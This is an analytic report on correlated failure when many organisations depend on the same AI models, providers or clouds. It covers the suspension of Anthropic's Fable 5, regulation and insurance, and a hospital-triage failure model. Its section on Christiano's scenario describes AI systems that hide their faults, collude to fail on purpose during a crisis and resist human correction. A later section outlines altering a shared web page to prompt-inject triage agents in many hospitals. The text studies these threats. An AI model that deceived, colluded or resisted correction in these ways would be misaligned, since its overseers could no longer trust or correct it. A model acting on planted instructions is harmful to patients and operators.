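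Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the clearest way to avoid depending on a provider, because nobody can switch off a copy on a customer's own computers. So far few American businesses use them. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) estimates their use from payments to platforms that sell access to many models, including open ones. Of the businesses that spend money on AI, 6.4 percent used such platforms in the August data, up from 4.5 percent in January. The true share for open models is lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones.

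Different companies can end up building their products on the same open model. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey, which used to customize models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, trained its new model on top of Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Harvey said the result beat both Kimi K3 and leading American models on complex legal tasks. If a bank and an insurer also build on Kimi K3, all three products could inherit the same flaw, even though they have different names, owners and servers.

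*The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report for businesses by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration, meaning reliance on a common provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation among separate systems, according to Cueto (2026) in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Hacker and colleagues similarly distinguish single-model from multi-model risk. An insurer might first notice correlation as a run of similar claims or lawsuits against companies that share no supplier.

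The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is good evidence of what people in insurance worry about, and its distinction helps work out what a second supplier is worth.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What remains shared |
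|---|---|---|
| One model through two cloud companies | An outage at one cloud, and some serving faults | The model's flaws, and its withdrawal |
| Two models from one provider | Withdrawal of one model | Outages and disputes that affect the whole provider |
| Two providers on one cloud | Faults at either provider | The cloud |
| Two providers on separate clouds | Most outages | Mistakes both models learned from similar data |
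| An open model on the customer's own computers | Outages and withdrawal elsewhere | Flaws inherited from the parent model |

Customers can easily misjudge which row they are in. Google's cloud, for instance, sells Claude as well as Gemini, so a company that buys both there relies on two developers but only one cloud. Developers' chips overlap too, since most use Nvidia's for at least part of their work.

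### When a model or the cloud beneath it disappears

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. The US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't control access by nationality, according to *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026).

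Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government believed someone had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company considered the finding minor and objected to the recall of a model released to hundreds of millions of people. The trigger was a legal order, which can stop a properly working model as completely as a technical fault can.

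Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had a fallback whether or not they had planned one. The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that new requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions in progress ended in errors. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* warns that software with a withdrawn model's name hard-coded could fail until someone changed the name. Buying Claude through another company's cloud didn't help, because the order covered the models wherever Anthropic sold them.

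Computer security teams lost the most. Some had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, and more than a hundred executives signed a letter complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes people frustrated at losing time and research, but none of them said their company had stopped operating.

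That is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on it, and those that had adopted it still had their staff and software from the week before. A model in use for three years would be a much harder test.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new safeguards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and Anthropic sent some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary coding. So customers who had waited 19 days for its return got back a somewhat different product.

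Government action can restrict access for customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, after a dispute over military uses, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", so the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Claude. Partners that had built their work on Claude needed a replacement, even though the model still worked for everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had to go through a government preview before their wider release in July.

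An outage in shared infrastructure can disrupt competing AI services at the same time. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of services for much of the day, including Perplexity. Four weeks later, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed for several hours after a file for detecting automated traffic grew larger than its software could handle. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who kept a Claude subscription in case ChatGPT failed could have found both unavailable. Companies that reached a model without going through Cloudflare had a better chance of keeping access.

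### What governments could do, and at what price

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating suppliers as a shared risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors inspect technology suppliers they consider critical to finance, and requires banks to plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 entries, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks get their AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it.

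Britain's equivalent rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury decides which suppliers they cover. A year later it had designated none, and a parliamentary committee pressed it to include the main AI and cloud companies.

Such rules can make a supplier more reliable without making anyone less dependent on it. They may even increase dependence, since inspections are harder for a small provider to afford than for a large one, and a cautious bank may prefer a supplier that regulators already supervise. The rules also apply only to finance. A hospital that uses the same model benefits from whatever the provider improves, but nobody requires the hospital to have an exit plan.

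Competition law covers more of the economy but is poorly suited to the problem. Authorities can stop a company from forcing customers to take its AI with its office software, or block it from buying a rival. They generally can't act against a company because customers prefer its product, and they would have no objection to two equally large rivals whose models make the same mistakes. Even an obvious target can fall outside the rules, as when Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for investigation as a merger. Breaking up a provider would also mean paying for training more than once, which would raise prices for customers.

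Governments could instead buy a second model, because they can count benefits to other people that no single company would pay for. Suppose an agency's work is worth $100,000 a day, and a second model costs $400,000 a year to test, connect and keep ready. Without a fallback, a 19-day withdrawal like Fable 5's would cost the agency $1.9 million. The second model would pay for itself if such withdrawals happened more than about once every five years, even without counting the benefits to others.

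The purchase would also help keep another developer in business as a reserve, like the normal corn seed that helped farmers recover after 1970. But some of the agency's work would go to a less accurate model, and a careless buyer could pay for a second product built on the same parent model as the first.

To avoid that mistake, buyers need to know which model a product uses. The seller's name is a poor guide, since models from Google and Writer turned out to be nearly identical. The Zurich study advises companies to trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, which would be much easier if sellers had to name the underlying model, its parent model and the cloud it runs on.

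Disclosing which models a product uses costs less than the other measures, but a public list would also show attackers which products one successful attack would reach. Sellers could instead tell customers and regulators in confidence. They would have to keep this information up to date, since software that chooses among several models may switch between requests.

Disclosure alone doesn't give buyers a reason to choose a less popular model, but insurers might, because they pay when many customers fail together. An insurer that covers 500 clinics with the same note-taking model could receive 500 claims at once, so it would have reason to charge less to a clinic that uses something else or can show that its staff can work without the model. The Zurich study treats rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as possible signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. In August 2026 insurers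 were mostly still clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. For the largest losses, the study suggests that governments may have to share the cost with insurers, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters.

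## Whether simultaneous failure could reach catastrophic scale

A catastrophe here means millions of deaths or a lasting loss of a society's ability to function. A failure could be large enough for insurers to need government help paying claims and still fall far short of that. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day, so a failure that killed a million people in a month would raise daily deaths by about 33,000, or roughly a fifth.

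For a shared model to do that much harm, four conditions would have to hold together:

- One model, or several that make the same mistakes, runs many vital functions, such as hospitals, electricity, water and food distribution.
- A trigger reaches most of these deployments within a short time.
- Each failure does serious harm before anyone stops it.
- Fallbacks are missing, or they can't cope because every service needs them at once.

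No single author divides the question this way, but most arguments on either side are about one or two of these conditions.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The best-known argument that automated systems could fail together catastrophically comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *What failure looks like* describes a society that has gradually handed much of its economy, law enforcement and military to machine-learning systems.

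Some of these systems seek influence for its own sake. Training doesn't remove them, because developers keep the systems that perform well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence. These systems are useful and look harmless for a long time. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes the money and runs, and people deal with it. Christiano worries that if people get good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all."

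Christiano argues that society could eventually become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at once. After that point, influence-seeking systems may gain more from a collapse than from cooperating. He expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. The growing disturbance pushes other systems further from their training conditions, so they fail too, while frightened people also make mistakes.

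He was describing what failure would look like, not forecasting it. In the comments, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He argued that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered that a catastrophe might still be the faster or surer route to power, for instance if the systems expected people to take their influence back. He added that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo thought the outcome would depend on whether enough systems could act together while others opposed them. He thought this would be hard if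 each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

Carl Shulman complained in the same discussion that Christiano's wording hid how violent the ending would be, since the systems would end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the story. Military control matters for the death toll because it is much easier to see how armed machines could kill millions than how faulty office software could.

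### What survives without goals

A shared flaw can make many systems fail at once without any of them intending to. If the systems in Christiano's story had no goals, they would have no reason to fail at the worst possible moment, hide their faults until then or resist repair afterward. If they failed during a crisis, it would be because the crisis triggered the flaw.

The rest of the argument holds up fairly well without the assumption that the software has goals. People can still come to depend on such software, and a shock can expose it to conditions it wasn't trained for, as Covid did to the sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals within a few weeks. This version also avoids Ngo's objection about incentives, because software without goals has nothing to lose in a catastrophe and no reason to police other software.

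Christiano's later accounts help separate the two versions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said they couldn't go back because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them. Only the second reason requires the AI systems to have goals. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that people who deploy AI in a field now often have to understand that field quite well, but that AI may take over deployment too. If so, fewer people would know how to run the service by hand.

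Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, lists five reasons a society might be unable to reverse course: competition, lobbying, real doubt about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI, and opposition from the AI systems. Only the last requires systems with aims of their own. But Clarke was writing about the first half of Christiano's story, in which people gradually lose control because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and even those systems may not be simple tools. One reader, replying to a summary of the debate on LessWrong, insisted that they are neither narrow nor lacking in agency.

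If the model has no goals, it is harder to explain why the damage would last, because nothing would oppose people who switched it off and replaced it. Society would stay broken only if people had lost the ability both to do the work themselves and to build a replacement.

A different claim is that copies of one model might fail together on purpose, because they share an aim and each can predict what the others will do. They might then overcome the coordination problem that Ngo thought decisive, perhaps without communicating. This would be more dangerous than a shared flaw, since the copies could behave well in every test and choose when to fail. But deliberate failure also requires much more than a shared flaw does, because the copies would need an aim that extends beyond each one's own task and the ability to hide it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have raised concerns about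 both collusion and correlated failure among AI agents, but that the empirical evidence is still limited.

### Why failures have stayed bounded

Simultaneous failures have happened many times, and people have recovered from them. Nearly all the machines that CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled in 2024 were working again ten days later. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals reopened their systems within days. On April 28, 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Operators had restored most of it by the next morning, using power from France and Morocco and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity.

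In each case the recovery used something that the failure hadn't reached. Vital services usually have such fallbacks because they were already having breakdowns long before AI. Hospitals have paper forms, and electricity companies can send crews to close circuit breakers by hand.

Large failures also tend to be short because people notice them, as ChatGPT's users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. People would notice a flaw that killed thousands a day in many places much faster. A failure would have to be hard to recognize, or hard to stop once recognized, to do enormous harm.

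Most deployments also can't hurt anyone directly. A model that misreads a contract may cost somebody money, but it can't shut down a water plant. Discussing how people might lose control of AI, Bengio and colleagues write that the damage a deployment could do depends partly on how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A flaw in a model with a billion users may therefore be less dangerous than a flaw in one that controls a large country's electricity.

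Past failures are good evidence about how severe a simultaneous failure would be today, but weaker evidence about the future. They struck services that people still knew how to run without the failed software. The record is also short, so it may not include rare joint failures.

### What AI may do without approval

The number of organizations that use AI is a poor measure of how much authority they give it. In finance, far more firms use AI than give it authority over investments. A count of hospitals that use AI would similarly include both those that use it to draft notes and those that let it decide who sees a doctor.

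Much medical AI gives advice that a person can reject, such as the alerts Epic's sepsis model sends to nurses, but a growing number of systems act without that check. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Both permissions are narrow, but they show that regulators will remove the human step where a task is routine.

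For decades, power grids have used automatic controls that act without human approval. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and control software adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand. These systems mostly follow fixed rules, so engineers can predict what they will do. Operators have used machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but people and older control systems can still respond.

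Australia's Robodebt program is a warning from before language models. From 2015 to 2019, it used a simple formula to compare welfare payments with averaged tax records and sent people demands for repayment, largely without an official checking each case. The government eventually agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The failure went on for years because the people it harmed had to disprove their debts one at a time.

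Formal approval can also be a weaker check than it looks. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. A hospital discourages corrections in the same way if it lets nurses overrule a triage program but requires a written reason each time.

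### A triage model in an epidemic

This example shows how the four conditions interact. Suppose a country's hospitals all use one AI model for triage, deciding which emergency patients need care first. A new disease can leave people dangerously short of oxygen without making them feel breathless, as Covid sometimes did. The model has learned to treat breathlessness as the warning sign of low oxygen.

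Emergency departments receive 80,000 patients a day, and 64,000 of them go to hospitals that use the model. Five percent of those, or 3,200, are dangerously ill, and half of these, or 1,600, have the new disease. The model marks 800 of the 1,600 as able to wait. The delay raises each one's chance of dying by 20 percentage points, so the flaw causes 160 extra deaths a day.

In the basic case, the disease reaches every hospital on the same day. After five days the staff realize what is wrong, switch the model off and sort all patients themselves. The table changes one assumption at a time.

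| Assumption | Extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 800 |
| Half as many patients go to hospitals with this model | 400 |
| The disease reaches hospitals evenly over three weeks, and all of them switch the model off five days after the first cases | about 95 |
| Nurses catch half of the wrong ratings in time | 400 |
| Staff can sort only half of the patients by hand, so hospitals leave the model on until the provider repairs it after 60 days | 9,600 |

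Hospitals in the last row leave a faulty model on because switching it off would be worse. Without it, 32,000 patients a day would go unsorted, including 1,600 who are dangerously ill. If their delay is equally harmful, 320 of them would die, twice as many as the flaw kills. The two choices lead to the same number of deaths when staff can sort 75 percent of patients by hand. Below that level, leaving the model on causes fewer deaths even after a hospital has identified the flaw.

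If enough staff can take over the model's work, the harm from a simultaneous failure ends when people recognize the problem. Otherwise, it continues until the provider has a repair, and in an epidemic the provider may first need weeks of data about the new disease.

These numbers are still far below a million. Even if the model failed completely and nobody could sort patients by hand, the same assumptions give 640 extra deaths a day, or about 234,000 a year. That would be a national disaster, but at that rate triage failures in one country would take more than four years to kill a million people. The estimate is also probably too high, since untrained staff would still notice many of the sickest patients.

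To reach catastrophic scale, the failure would have to last for months in many countries, or disable other services too. If several services fail at once, fallbacks that look adequate separately can fail together. Suppose the emergency plans for hospitals, electricity and water all rely on the same reserve of 10,000 soldiers and retired workers, and each service would need 8,000 of them. The reserve is large enough if one service fails, but two would need 16,000 people. Dung and Mai make a similar point about AI safety techniques, arguing that the value of several layers of protection depends on how correlated their failures are.

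### An attacker who can choose the moment

An epidemic reaches hospitals at different times, so some get a warning, but an attacker could strike them all at once. In the example, striking on one day instead of over three weeks raises deaths from about 95 to 800. The attacker could also wait until many nurses were ill and the reserve was already at work.

One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a website or a database. Bengio and colleagues say these attacks are especially hard to defend against because they arrive through content neither the user nor the developer controls. If triage agents in every hospital consulted the same public page about the new disease, altering it could affect them all.

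In December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also flooded a call center with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. But the attackers couldn't remove the manual controls, so crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

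An attacker who tests a flaw widely risks revealing it, and one who saves it for the right moment may lose it when the provider changes the model. If the provider updates the model every three months, and each update has an even chance of breaking the attack, the attack has a 6 percent chance of still working after a year. Differences between deployments also hinder attackers, as they did with the PHP flaws of October 2026. These obstacles matter less for the attackers most likely to want a catastrophe, because a government with a large budget could collect several attacks and keep testing them on its own copies.

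### How fallbacks wear out

Manual skills fade when people stop using them. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors had become worse at detecting tumors without AI three months after they began using it. The doctors, at centers in Poland, were looking for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found at least one in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth.

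The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying, because these were trained doctors who had used AI for only a few months. A separate survey of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. This evidence is weaker, because people who think less critically may choose to use AI more.

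Staff turnover can do more damage than fading skill. Suppose 10 percent of triage nurses leave each year, and their replacements learn only to work with the model. After three years, 73 percent of the nurses will have ever sorted patients without it, below the 75 percent needed for switching off the faulty model to make sense. After ten years, the share will be 35 percent. The hospital's performance could improve throughout that time, so managers would have no obvious reason to worry.

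Clarke uses farming as a precedent. Agriculture arguably made many people's lives worse, but societies couldn't easily give it up, partly because they had lost the skills of hunting and gathering.

Organizations can slow the loss of skill by paying for practice. Airline pilots regularly rehearse failures in simulators, and some researchers have proposed "reliance drills" that test whether employees depend too heavily on AI. A hospital could run its triage by hand for one shift a month. The drill would cost money and probably cause a few mistakes, and it would help only in a rare emergency, so a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to cancel it.

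### Estimates of the probability

The closest thing to an estimate is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts who said they knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their own.

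On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. Without new steps, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance. Correlated failure was not on the list, and the nearest categories were AI that isn't capable or robust enough for its task, and risks from many AI agents interacting. One expert thought a catastrophe was possible if "fragile AI components underpin critical national infrastructure or defense systems without fallback mechanisms." Another thought developers could easily avoid a financial meltdown caused by correlated agents, perhaps by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing one another through it.

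These percentages cover events far less severe than a disaster that kills millions. The study counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also losses above $100 billion, which is a little more than the American economy produces in a day. It also gave the example of several countries losing power, so the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would arguably have qualified. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialize in AI risk, not forecasting, and may be more worried than most. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

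Adding the 24 risks together would also be a mistake. If each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 percent if they were independent, but only 5 percent if they always occurred together. The study didn't cover how the risks were related, but Saeri and colleagues think they are probably correlated.

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident with an event tree, which starts with an initial fault and branches according to whether each safety system works. The four conditions could form such a tree. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts on catastrophic AI risks often dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. There is also no record of comparable accidents from which to estimate those values.

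Multiplying separate guesses for the four conditions could also give a badly misleading answer, because the conditions may have a common cause. A country that automates heavily to save money is likely to use the cheapest popular model, remove human approval and cut the staff who could replace it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country does this, and that each condition then has an independent 60 percent chance of holding during some future crisis, compared with 5 percent otherwise. Each condition has a 10.5 percent chance overall, and multiplying the four gives about 1 in 8,200. The actual chance that all four hold is about 1 in 77, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the country automates heavily.
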